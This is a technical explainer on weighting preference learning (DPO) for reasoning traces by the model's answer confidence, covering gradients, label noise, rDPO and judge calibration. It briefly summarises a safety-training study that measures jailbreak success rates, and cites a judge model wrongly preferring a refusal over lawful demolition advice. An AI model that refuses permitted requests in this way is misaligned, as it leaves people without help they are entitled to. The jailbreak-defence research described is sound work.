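# Weighting preference learning on reasoning traces by the model's confidence in its final answer

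## What is preference learning on reasoning traces?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between outputs. A person or a program marks one of two outputs for the same prompt as better, and training then makes that output more likely relative to the other. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. When such a model learns from comparisons, each side usually consists of a trace and the answer that followed it. One proposal is to weight the comparisons according to the probability the model assigned to the final answers after writing its traces.

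A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Write x for the prompt, r for the trace, a for the final answer and π for the model in training, which the field calls the policy. Since the answer comes after the trace, the product splits where the trace stops:

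π(r, a | x) = π(r | x) · π(a | x, r)

The first factor on the right side is the probability that the model writes this trace given the prompt. The second is the probability that it gives this answer given the prompt and the trace.

In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and the two terms differ enormously in size. A trace of 2,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 per token has a log-probability of about −446, while a two-token answer might add −0.3. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, start from this factorisation and blame the trace for much of the instability in training: traces vary so much in length and content that the log-probability of the whole output swings widely from sample to sample. (A preference about answers alone would, strictly, call for the answer's probability summed over every trace the model might have written. Nobody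 can compute that sum, so in practice the one sampled trace stands in for all of them.)

### From a comparison to a loss

The usual mathematical model of comparisons is much older than language models. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each item a score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between scores. For two outputs y₁ and y₂ with scores s₁ and s₂,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

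where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The older recipe for using this model has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model, which learns the scores from human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards outputs with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the same goal as the reinforcement learning stage: make the average score high, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is normally the policy as it stood before this training began. A constant β sets how heavy the penalty is. The best possible policy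 for that goal has a known form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible outputs, so computing it is hopeless, but the derivation never needs its value. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores matters there, and both outputs belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. With the policy in training in place of the optimal one, y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is the margin:

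m = β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The chosen output wins with probability σ(m). Training looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, for each pair,

loss = −log σ(m)

For a reasoning model, y is the trace and the answer together, so both contribute to m.

The gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the model's parameters change, follows in one line of calculus:

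∇loss = −σ(−m) ∇m, with ∇m = β( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) )

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales the update. It is 0.5 at m = 0, about 0.05 at m = 3, where the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and about 0.95 at m = −3, where it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same margin. Pairs the model ranks incorrectly therefore get larger updates than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov's team also tried a naive version without this factor and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

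So DPO has its own weight, which depends on the margin. The margin only measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each of the two outputs, not how probable either output was to begin with.

### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs are easier to build for mathematics than for chat replies, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one and nobody has to judge which of two texts is better. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) built pairs this way, and its method is now the standard historical example.

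The researchers started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, the model wrote 30 solutions, each a trace with a final answer in a fixed format. A solution counted as right if its answer matched the dataset's exactly. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so that every problem had a solution to prefer, and dropped problems where every sample was right, because there was no wrong solution to reject. They then paired right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. After training on these pairs, the new model wrote fresh solutions to the same problems and the process repeated.

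Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. The last round added only half a point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same method raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%.

Those gains came from combining DPO with a second loss term, which Pang and colleagues added to directly raise the probability of the chosen output. On the same first-round pairs, plain DPO reached 61.8%, below the 63.5% from training the model to imitate the dataset's worked solutions. Their plots show that the chosen solutions became less probable as plain DPO training went on, which may explain the lower score. The margin can still grow when this happens, as long as the rejected output loses probability faster.

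The check in this method covers the final answer and nothing else. Every trace gets its label from where it ended up.

Developers have since moved most training on tasks with checkable answers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and the result serves as the reward, without preference pairs. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this objective as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers the wider shift from preference optimization for general assistant quality towards training on long traces and checked rewards. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls imitation training followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. Some pipelines still use preference learning as a further stage,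 but the contents of the pairs are rather different from those in 2024.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with DPO after imitation training and before reinforcement learning. It built the preference pairs without checking answers, on the assumption that a larger model reasons better. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen output came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected output from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, both with their reasoning traces. Further imitation of the large model's outputs had made Olmo worse, but the same outputs helped when each was paired with one from the much weaker model. This data is off-policy because other models wrote it, whereas on-policy data is sampled from the current version of the model being trained.

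Preference learning is the last training stage for Mistral's small reasoning models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the policy writes two responses, the software strips out the thinking, and a reward model estimates which of the remaining texts is better. The loss then weights each response by its estimated probability of being the preferred one. This is a kind of confidence weighting, but it uses the reward model's confidence in its comparison rather than the policy's confidence in its answer.

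The Swiss AI Initiative went further and left traces out of preference learning altogether in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). After reinforcement learning on checked answers, a judge model scored samples that the current policy generated with thinking switched off, 12 per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter version. The best and worst samples formed a pair. The 70-billion version had a round of DPO on other models' outputs before this stage. Average scores with thinking switched on still rose, by 4.2 points for the 8-billion version and 6.6 for the 70-billion version.

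### Answer confidence

Answer confidence is the second factor of the factorisation, the probability of the final answer given the prompt and the one trace that preceded it:

c = π(a | x, r)

If the answer has several tokens, c is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the answer after a trace is "42", which the model writes as two tokens, "4" and "2". It gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and gives "2" a probability of 0.8 after "4", so c = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The product doesn't include the probabilities of the trace's tokens, but both answer probabilities depend on the trace.

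Computing c takes almost no extra computation because DPO already needs the log-probability of every token in both outputs, so c only requires a separate sum over the answer tokens. This requires knowing where the answer starts, which is simple with a fixed format like the one Pang and colleagues used and harder in open conversation. Each pair yields two values, c⁺ for the chosen answer and c⁻ for the rejected one.

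Confidence weighting fits best when the answer is short and the policy wrote it. A 500-token chat reply has an extremely small probability, however good it is. With pairs like Olmo's, the confidence c would be the policy's probability for another model's answer, given that model's trace.

Confidence here is just a name for a probability, and whether it deserves the name is a separate question. There are plenty of rival measures. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, set several of them side by side, most of which cover the whole output and not only the answer:

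- Average log-probability is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the output.
- Perplexity is the exponential of minus that mean, so a lower value means more confidence.
- Negative entropy measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is, averaged over positions.
- The Gini score is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities, averaged in the same way.
- Self-certainty is the average distance of the next-token distributions from a uniform one.
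- Self-consistency looks at how many of a model's sampled outputs end in the same answer.
- Self-evaluation is the probability of "yes" when a prompt asks the model whether its own answer is right.

The standard DPO loss uses none of these as a weight. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert writes that DPO "treats every pair of preference data with equal weight". He means that a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one, but DPO also weights pairs equally regardless of answer confidence. The answer's probability enters the margin only as a ratio to the reference model's, so raising a chosen answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds as much to m as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90.

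At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin m is zero. Every pair therefore has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a σ(−m) of one half, whether the chosen answer had a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 after its trace.

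## How does a confidence weight change the loss?

A confidence weight breaks this tie by multiplying each pair's loss by a number w. The most direct version multiplies the two answer confidences together:

weighted loss = −w log σ(m), with w = c⁺ × c⁻

Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so w does too, and it is close to 1 only if the model was nearly sure of both answers. This can happen even when the answers contradict each other, because each confidence is conditioned on its own trace, so c⁺ and c⁻ needn't add up to 1.

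If training treats w as a constant, the gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient times w:

∇loss = −w σ(−m) ∇m

The weight w changes the size of each pair's update but not its direction. Because the margin m compares whole outputs, a confidence score computed from two or three answer tokens also scales the training signal for thousands of trace tokens. The variance that Zhu and colleagues attribute to sampled traces remains in ∇m, and a low w shrinks the noise and the useful signal together.

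Each update now scales with the product of w, which reflects the model's confidence in its final answers, and DPO's own σ(−m), which is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. For a pair with w = 0.855, this product is 0.81 if the model ranks the pair incorrectly, at m = −3, and 0.04 if it ranks the pair correctly, at m = 3. For a pair with w = 0.06 at m = −3, it is 0.06. So an incorrectly ranked pair with low-confidence answers gets about as small an update as a high-confidence pair the model already ranks correctly.

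*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to counteract σ(−m) directly, using the weight σ(m)^γ, where γ is a small constant. This weight shrinks the loss on pairs the model ranks incorrectly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 54.7% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark, compared with 48.2% after plain DPO. A weight that favoured incorrectly ranked pairs did worse than plain DPO. These results are for weighting by margin on chat data, and they apply to answer confidence only to the extent that the pairs with unsure answers are also the ones the model ranks incorrectly.

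### Detaching the weight

The policy itself supplies w, so w changes whenever the policy's parameters change. Unless the programmer blocks it, the software differentiates through the weight as well, and the gradient gains a second term:

∇loss = −w σ(−m) ∇m − log σ(m) ∇w

Since log σ(m) is always negative, a step against this gradient lowers w. The downward pressure on w is −log σ(m), which is 0.05 at m = 3, 0.69 at m = 0 and 3.05 at m = −3, so it is strongest on the pairs the model ranks incorrectly. Training can then reduce the loss on those pairs by making the model less confident in its answers, without improving the ranking.

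The effect is not small. In the update, the log-probability of the chosen answer has the coefficient

w ( β σ(−m) + log σ(m) )

With β = 0.1 and m = 0, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.69. DPO pushes the chosen answer up with strength 0.05, but the extra term pushes it down with strength 0.69. The bracket is negative at every margin for any β up to 1, so this version of the loss would train the model away from the answers it should prefer.

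The remedy is to detach the weight, or apply a stop-gradient, which means computing w and then treating it as a constant. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes a relative of DPO with weighted pairs, blocks gradients through the weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO, a method that weights pairs by the probability of whole outputs, and explains that detaching the weight stops the model from lowering its loss by changing the weight.

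Liu and colleagues do differentiate through their weight, which works because γ is only 0.05. Doing so multiplies the update by 1 + γ log σ(m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.97 at m = 0 and turns negative only when m falls below about −20. With γ = 1, it would turn negative below about −0.5, and many incorrectly ranked pairs would update the model in the wrong direction.

### Three pairs

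Suppose a batch holds three pairs. In pair A, the model's confidence is 0.95 for the chosen answer and 0.90 for the rejected one. In pair B the confidences are 0.90 and 0.20, and in pair C they are 0.30 and 0.20. The weights are 0.855, 0.18 and 0.06.

At the start of training every m is zero, so w alone sets the relative size of the updates. Pair A supplies about 78% of the total, B 16% and C 5%, where plain DPO would give each a third. (These are shares of the coefficients. The gradients ∇m also differ in length and direction from pair to pair.)

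Concentrating the update like this makes it noisier, as if the batch were smaller. A standard measure is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of pairs if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single pair has all the weight. Here it is 1.095² / 0.767, or about 1.56 out of 3. A batch of 128 pairs with the same mix of confidences would average out noise about as well as 67 equally weighted pairs. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally noisy, but the case for confidence weighting is that they aren't. If pairs like C are much noisier than pairs like A, the benefit of giving them less weight can outweigh the loss in effective sample size.

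The shares also change during training. Once pair A reaches a margin of 3, its combined factor falls to 0.04. If B and C are still at a margin of zero, their factors are 0.09 and 0.03, so the shares of A, B and C become 25%, 56% and 19%. The low-weight pairs therefore have a larger share later, provided training lasts long enough.

### Other ways to set the weight

The product is only one option. The table shows how several rules would divide the first update among the same three pairs.

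| Rule | Pair A (0.95, 0.90) | Pair B (0.90, 0.20) | Pair C (0.30, 0.20) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 |
| Product of confidences | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1.56 |
| Smaller of the two | 69% | 15% | 15% | 1.90 |
| Chosen answer only | 44% | 42% | 14% | 2.56 |
| Drop the pair if either is below 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The minimum depends only on the less certain answer, so it treats B and C alike. The product reflects uncertainty in both answers. It also lowers the weight when answers are longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a confidence of 0.59, and two such answers give a weight of 0.35. Developers can avoid this by taking the average per token instead.

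Weighting by confidence in the chosen answer alone gives pair B almost full weight. This makes sense if a low-confidence rejected answer does no harm, but it makes the weight depend on which output was chosen, which affects what the model learns.

A hard cut-off is simple, and a developer can apply it before training to save computation on the dropped pairs. However, it treats nearly equal confidences differently. With a threshold of 0.5, a pair at 0.49 is dropped and a pair at 0.51 is kept. A smooth weight avoids this jump but depends on the exact confidence values. If the model gives 0.95 to answers that are right 70% of the time, a smooth weight will be too large, whereas a cut-off at 0.5 would keep the pair at either value.

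The three product weights average 0.365, so the weighting also shrinks the loss overall, which with plain gradient descent has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to about a third. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of a constant reduction but not a change from one batch to the next. An experiment that compares weighted with unweighted DPO at the same learning rate may therefore measure the effect of smaller updates as well as the effect of weighting some pairs more than others.

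Dividing each weight by the batch average brings their mean to 1, so the three weights become 2.34, 0.49 and 0.16. Each weight then depends only on confidence relative to the rest of the batch. A batch of equally unsure answers therefore gets a full-sized update, and with one pair per batch the weight is always 1.

Some normalisations also flatten the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (2024) applies a softmax to the weights in its ranking version of DPO, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. The same step would turn the product shares of 78%, 16% and 5% into 51%, 26% and 23%. *Soft Preference Optimization* applies a logistic function to the difference between each pair's probability and the batch average. By its formula, no pair in a batch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, whereas A has 14 times the weight of C.

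### Weighting part of an output

All these rules give one number to the whole pair. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) weight the trace and the answer separately in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, which aims to make models safer. They inspected responses in which a model gave in to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals. In about 15% of these failures, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. A single label for the whole output can't rate the trace and the answer differently in such cases.

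Their method samples several responses per prompt and has a judge model score the harmfulness of each trace, each answer and each full response. Two responses form a pair if their full scores differ enough. The loss then has two parts:

loss = w_trace · loss_trace + w_answer · loss_answer

Each part is a DPO loss on its own segment, either the trace or the answer. Each segment's weight is its share of the gap in harmfulness. For example, if the traces differ by 1 point and the answers by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The weights add up to one for every pair, so they shift emphasis between the trace and the answer but not between pairs. A confidence weight on the pair instead shifts emphasis between pairs and leaves the balance within each pair unchanged.

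Splitting the loss into separate trace and answer terms changes the gradient whatever the weights are. In ordinary DPO, the trace and the answer share one margin m, and σ(−m) scales the gradient for both. If the trace alone raises m to 3, this factor drops to about 0.05, so the answer tokens get very little gradient even if they contribute nothing to the margin. With separate losses, the factor for the answer stays at σ(0) = 0.5.

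The formula can also produce a negative weight in the cases that motivated it. Suppose the chosen response's answer is safer by 3 points but its trace is worse by 1. The weights are then 1.5 for the answer and −0.5 for the trace. The negative weight rewards the model for preferring the rejected trace, which is arguably right, but it also leaves the trace part of the loss with no lower limit.

Hu's team tested the method on four models with 20 kinds of jailbreak. Compared with plain DPO, the attacks' average success rate fell from 9.1% to 3.4% on Llama 2 7B, from 3.8% to 0.9% on Mistral 7B, and by less than half a point on two newer Llama models. Nearly all the improvement on Llama 2 and Mistral came from attacks in other languages. Accuracy on general knowledge questions rose on three models and fell on one. The largest rise, 13 points on Mistral, is doubtful because the paper lists the same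 accuracy and spread for plain DPO on Mistral as on Llama 2, which looks like a copying error.

In at least one case, changing the learning rate had a larger effect than adding the weights. On Llama 3.2 3B, switching from DPO to the weighted loss lowered attack success from 1.04% to 0.58%, but halving the learning rate of the weighted version raised it to 1.85%. A confidence weight could easily produce a difference of that size just by shrinking the updates.

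Other methods divide outputs differently or more finely. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also separates traces from answers, but compares several responses at once instead of pairs. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by the attention it receives when the model is asked which of two responses is better. Words such as "True", "Yes" and "No" get the largest weights.

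Token weights have to go inside the sigmoid because they multiply the terms that make up the margin. CAT, covered later, puts confidence there too. A weight inside the sigmoid changes both the size of the update and the margin needed to reach a given loss, while a weight outside changes only the size of the update. With a weight w inside, the loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(wm), so a pair with w = 0.06 needs a margin of 50 to reach the loss that an unweighted pair reaches at 3. Such a pair starts with a small update, but the update shrinks very slowly as the margin grows, so in a long training run the margin could end up larger than intended.

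### Does the weight change what the model finally learns?

Under ideal conditions it doesn't. *Soft Preference Optimization* proves this for its own loss, which compares the probabilities of two outputs directly, without a reference model. Training ends at the same policy whatever the weights: one that gives each output a probability proportional to exp(s/α), where s is the output's true score and α is a constant. The theorem has four conditions:

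- The policy is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate number for every possible output to every prompt.
- The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the data cover every pair of outputs in the right proportions, which in practice means an unlimited dataset.
- The weight is positive, and it is the same whichever of the two outputs won.
- No gradient flows through the weight.

A single pair of outputs shows why. Suppose people prefer the first output 70% of the time. Records that favor the first output push the margin m up, the rest push it down, and the two balance where σ(m) = 0.7. Multiplying both by the same w weakens them equally, so the balance point stays the same. This also holds for DPO's loss. The proof extends this to all pairs at once by showing that every step brings the policy closer to the final one and that the weights affect only the speed.

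The product and the minimum of the two confidences meet the condition on weights, but the confidence of the chosen answer alone does not. If the first output's answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the second's has 0.3, records where the first won count three times as much as records where the second won, which raises the first output's weighted share of wins from 70% to 87.5%. A cut-off also fails because it removes pairs by giving them zero weight, which may leave no data to determine some outputs' scores.

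The theorem also applies only when the preference loss is used alone. Developers often add a second term, such as a penalty for drifting from the reference model or the extra term in Pang's method. A low weight on the preferences makes that second term relatively stronger, so the weight does change the final policy.

Real training doesn't meet the first two conditions. A dataset usually records one choice per pair, so a preference that holds 70% of the time looks certain, and a mistaken label isn't offset by correct labels for the same pair. When a program checks the answers, the right answer is always preferred to the wrong one. Without conflicting labels, the loss has no balance point and keeps falling as the margin grows. What the model learns then depends on when training stops, and by that point the margins of the high-weight pairs have grown the most.

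A network also shares its parameters across all pairs instead of storing a separate number for each output, so pairs can conflict. Suppose A and C have opposite preference labels for outputs the network can't tell apart. With equal weights they cancel, and σ(m) settles at 0.5. With weights of 0.855 for A and 0.06 for C, it settles at 0.93 in A's favor. This helps if C's label was wrong but hurts if A's was.

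*Soft Preference Optimization* reports experiments that fit this picture. Weighting raised a Llama 2 model's win rate against the model it started from, from 60.8% to 61.6%. For a small story-writing model trained on data that marked the best of four stories, weighting raised the win rate against a model trained to imitate the top-ranked stories from 67.8% to 70.5%. Weighting made no difference when the data ranked all four stories. If the theorem's conditions had held and training had run to convergence, weighting would have produced no gains. The weights used the probability of whole outputs, so these experiments don't test weighting by confidence in the final answer.

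How much the weights affect a large network may depend on how long it trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights shifted the predictions early in training, but the shift had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data, because the networks could fit every training image and no longer had to trade one off against another. The same thing happened with a language model that judged paraphrases. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading mathematically, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found it again on images and synthetic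 data.

None of these experiments used preference pairs. But preference training is usually short, and Liu and colleagues made a single pass through their data, so the weights would still have most of their influence.

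## Why treat a low-confidence answer as noise?

If the weights affect the outcome of a short training run, a developer needs a reason to give low-confidence answers less influence. There are three arguments for doing so. An improbable answer may be a chance draw that misrepresents the trace before it, the preference label may be wrong, or the policy may write such an output so rarely that it hardly matters. Each argument rests on a different probability, and they don't all support the same weight.

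### A chance draw after the trace

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to its probabilities. Suppose a trace solves a problem correctly and leaves the model with a probability of 0.95 for the right answer, "42", and 0.05 for "24". About once in twenty draws, the model writes "24" and the answer checker marks the output wrong. The answer is wrong, but the label covers the whole output, so DPO lowers the probability of a trace that leads to the right answer 95% of the time. Conversely, a faulty trace may leave the model guessing among five options, and one guess in five is marked correct despite the faulty reasoning.

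What matters about a trace is the probability v that an answer drawn after it is right. A single draw is a very noisy measurement of v, and the confidence c limits how far off it can be. If the drawn answer is right, v is at least c. If it is wrong, v is at most 1 − c. For a pair with a right answer on the chosen side and a wrong one on the rejected side, this gives

v⁺ − v⁻ ≥ c⁺ + c⁻ − 1

So the chosen trace is certain to be better whenever the two confidences add up to more than 1. For the three pairs in the previous section, the lower limits are 0.85 for pair A, 0.10 for pair B and −0.50 for pair C. In pair C, the chosen trace might lead to the right answer 30% of the time and the rejected trace 80%, and training would then reinforce the worse trace.

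The product weight follows this limit closely when both confidences are high, because

c⁺ × c⁻ = (c⁺ + c⁻ − 1) + (1 − c⁺)(1 − c⁻)

The last term is small for confident answers, so pair A gets a weight of 0.855, close to its limit of 0.85. Pair B gets 0.18, compared with a limit of 0.10. Pair C still gets 0.06, although nothing guarantees that its traces are in the right order.

This is a decent case for the weight and doesn't assume that any labels are mistaken, but it covers only the trace. The answer "24" is wrong whatever came before it, and lowering its probability after a sound trace would prevent the slip. A weight on the whole pair shrinks that useful correction along with the misplaced penalty on the trace. The argument therefore fits a loss that separates the trace from the answer, like the one Hu and colleagues use, with the confidence weight applied only to the trace part.

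A developer can also remove this noise instead of discounting it. If only one string counts as right, v is the probability of that string after the trace, which the model can compute in one pass. If several strings count, the developer can sample 20 answers after the same trace and use the share that are right to estimate v. This estimate is far better than one verdict, and at two tokens per answer, the samples add 40 tokens to a trace of perhaps 2,000.

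Finally, c can reflect a slip only if it happens after the trace. If the slip comes earlier and the trace ends with "so the answer is 24", the model copies that conclusion with a confidence near 1, and the pair gets almost full weight.

### A wrong label

People and judge models make mistakes when they compare outputs. Suppose each recorded preference has a probability ε of being the wrong way round, regardless of what the two outputs contain. Let m be the margin with the truly better output in the chosen place. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct, and the gradient is the usual

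−σ(−m) ∇m

With probability ε the outputs have swapped places. The margin is then −m, the loss is −log σ(−m), and the gradient is

+σ(m) ∇m

The average over both cases is

−(1 − ε) σ(−m) ∇m + ε σ(m) ∇m

Replacing σ(m) with 1 − σ(−m) and collecting terms leaves

−(σ(−m) − ε) ∇m

Label errors thus subtract ε from the factor that scales DPO's updates. At the start of training, when m = 0, the factor is 0.5 − ε, so it is 0.4 if 10% of labels are wrong. If the labels are random, ε is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so the pair produces no update on average.

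Each record still moves the model, at m = 0 by half of ∇m in one direction or the other. These moves are noise until they cancel over many pairs. The factor for a single record is either σ(−m) or σ(−m) − 1. Those two values are always 1 apart, so with a label error rate of ε, the standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε)) at every margin. With ε = 0.05 and m = 0, the average factor is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With ε = 0.4, they are 0.10 and 0.49. If all the pairs push the model in the same direction, it takes about 100 pairs with the higher error rate to give an average as reliable as one pair with the lower rate. The argument for weighting is that doubtful labels add almost no signal and more noise, so training loses little by shrinking their updates.

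Another response to wrong labels is to correct the loss for them. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, does this with an estimate of ε. In the form that Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the loss for a pair as recorded is

[ (1 − ε) · (−log σ(m)) − ε · (−log σ(−m)) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where m is now the margin of the recorded order. The formula takes the ordinary loss and subtracts part of the loss the pair would have with its label reversed. Over correct and reversed records together, the unwanted parts cancel, and the average is exactly the DPO loss for correct labels.

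The rDPO correction makes individual updates larger. At m = 0, the factor on a recorded pair is 0.5/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.625 for ε = 0.1 and 2.5 for ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero. A developer who estimated ε separately for each pair would therefore give the most doubtful pairs the largest updates, the reverse of what a confidence weight does. The correction restores the average update but adds noise, whereas a confidence weight reduces noise but shrinks the average update. The conflict is milder in practice because rDPO normally uses one ε for the whole dataset, which Afzali and colleagues set to 0.1.

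The correction also keeps widening the margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly. With ε = 0.1, the factor never falls below 0.125, however large the margin grows, while plain DPO's factor goes to zero. Reversed records of the same pair would balance this effect, but a typical dataset has only one record per pair.

### Whose doubt is it?

The formulas above require an estimate of ε for each pair, and low confidence provides one only if it is the labeler's own. Afzali and colleagues test that case with confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO).

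They start with a dataset of human preferences and use the labels on a random 30% of it. A small model, either Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters or Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, learns from these labels to give each response a score. It then scores both responses in each pair from the other 70%, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response. A larger model trains on these machine-made labels. If d is the difference between the two scores, the pair's weight is

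w = 2σ(d) − 1

The weight is 0 for a tie, 0.46 for a lead of one point and 0.91 for a lead of three. If the small model's scores are well calibrated, its label is right with probability σ(d) and wrong with probability ε = 1 − σ(d), so the weight equals 1 − 2ε. At m = 0, label errors reduce the average update to this same fraction of a clean pair's, so pairs with little signal get little weight.

The small models agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time, on average, across Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data and the two combined. If we treat the human labels as correct, the error rate ε is 0.35, and the average update at the start of training is only 30% of what clean labels would give.

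The researchers measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's response to the one the same model gave before preference training. They compared plain DPO on all the human labels with the weighted loss on the machine-labelled 70%, across two pairs of models and four datasets. The weighted version beat plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 12.3 points, and lost the other by 2.0. The average rose from 66.4% to 68.8% for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and from 65.1% to 70.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another test, with human labels for only 20% of the data, the method reached 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for plain DPO on all the labels.

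The evidence for these wins over human labels is weak. Each figure comes from a single run. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses in its own training data, and its score measures only improvement over that starting point, so the models are compared against different baselines. The figures for human labels also vary a lot within the paper. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, one table gives 71.5% and another 64.4%. That 7.1-point difference is much larger than a winning margin of 0.6 or even 2 points.

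Comparing runs with the same machine-made labels gives clearer evidence about the weight. On the same combined data, the OPT model scored 65.9% with all labels weighted equally, 67.7% with only the most confident 30%, and 69.9% with the confidence weight. The Qwen model scored 63.2%, 71.3% and 75.2%. Discarding the least confident 70% of the labels improved both models, which makes sense if those labels were close to random.

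In the Qwen runs, replacing the weight 2σ(d) − 1 with σ(d), which gives a tied pair a weight of 0.5 instead of zero, lowered the average score from 72.7% to 69.4%. This is consistent with the derivation, which gives no weight to a label that is no better than a coin flip. But σ(d) also makes all the updates larger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

They also combined the weight with rDPO. On human labels, rDPO's correction alone did not help. It averaged 56.3% against 58.4% for DPO with a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, and 73.5% against 73.7% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With machine-made labels and the confidence weight, rDPO reached 62.7% and 77.3%, compared with 60.3% and 75.6% for weighted DPO. The two methods can evidently work together when rDPO uses a single ε for all pairs and the weight distinguishes between them.

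*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an annotator's low confidence predicts its errors. Its judge, built on Qwen3-14B, reads two responses and answers "A" or "B". The judge's confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts. The researchers split the verdicts at a gap of 5 and compared them with the correct labels on three benchmarks for judges. The last column of the table below converts each error rate ε into the ideal CW-PO weight, 1 − 2ε.

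| Benchmark | Verdicts above the threshold | Errors above | Errors below | 1 − 2ε, above and below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 0.94 and 0.62 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 0.54 and 0.14 |

Less confident verdicts were wrong more often on every benchmark. The trend also appeared in six other models, so it isn't specific to one judge.

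But the judge's probabilities are far too high. A gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so a calibrated judge would be wrong less than 0.7% of the time above the threshold, while this judge was wrong 3% to 23% of the time. A weight computed from its probabilities would be at least 0.98 for all of these verdicts, even on JudgeBench, where their error rate justifies only 0.54. The judge's confidence is useful for ranking verdicts, but a developer would have to rescale it against known labels before using it to estimate ε.

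Some of the confident errors are also systematic. In one example, the owner of a building asked about destroying it. The judge preferred a refusal to careful advice about lawful demolition, with a gap of 5.62. If a judge repeatedly makes this mistake with high confidence, the errors don't cancel across pairs, and weighting by confidence makes them count for more.

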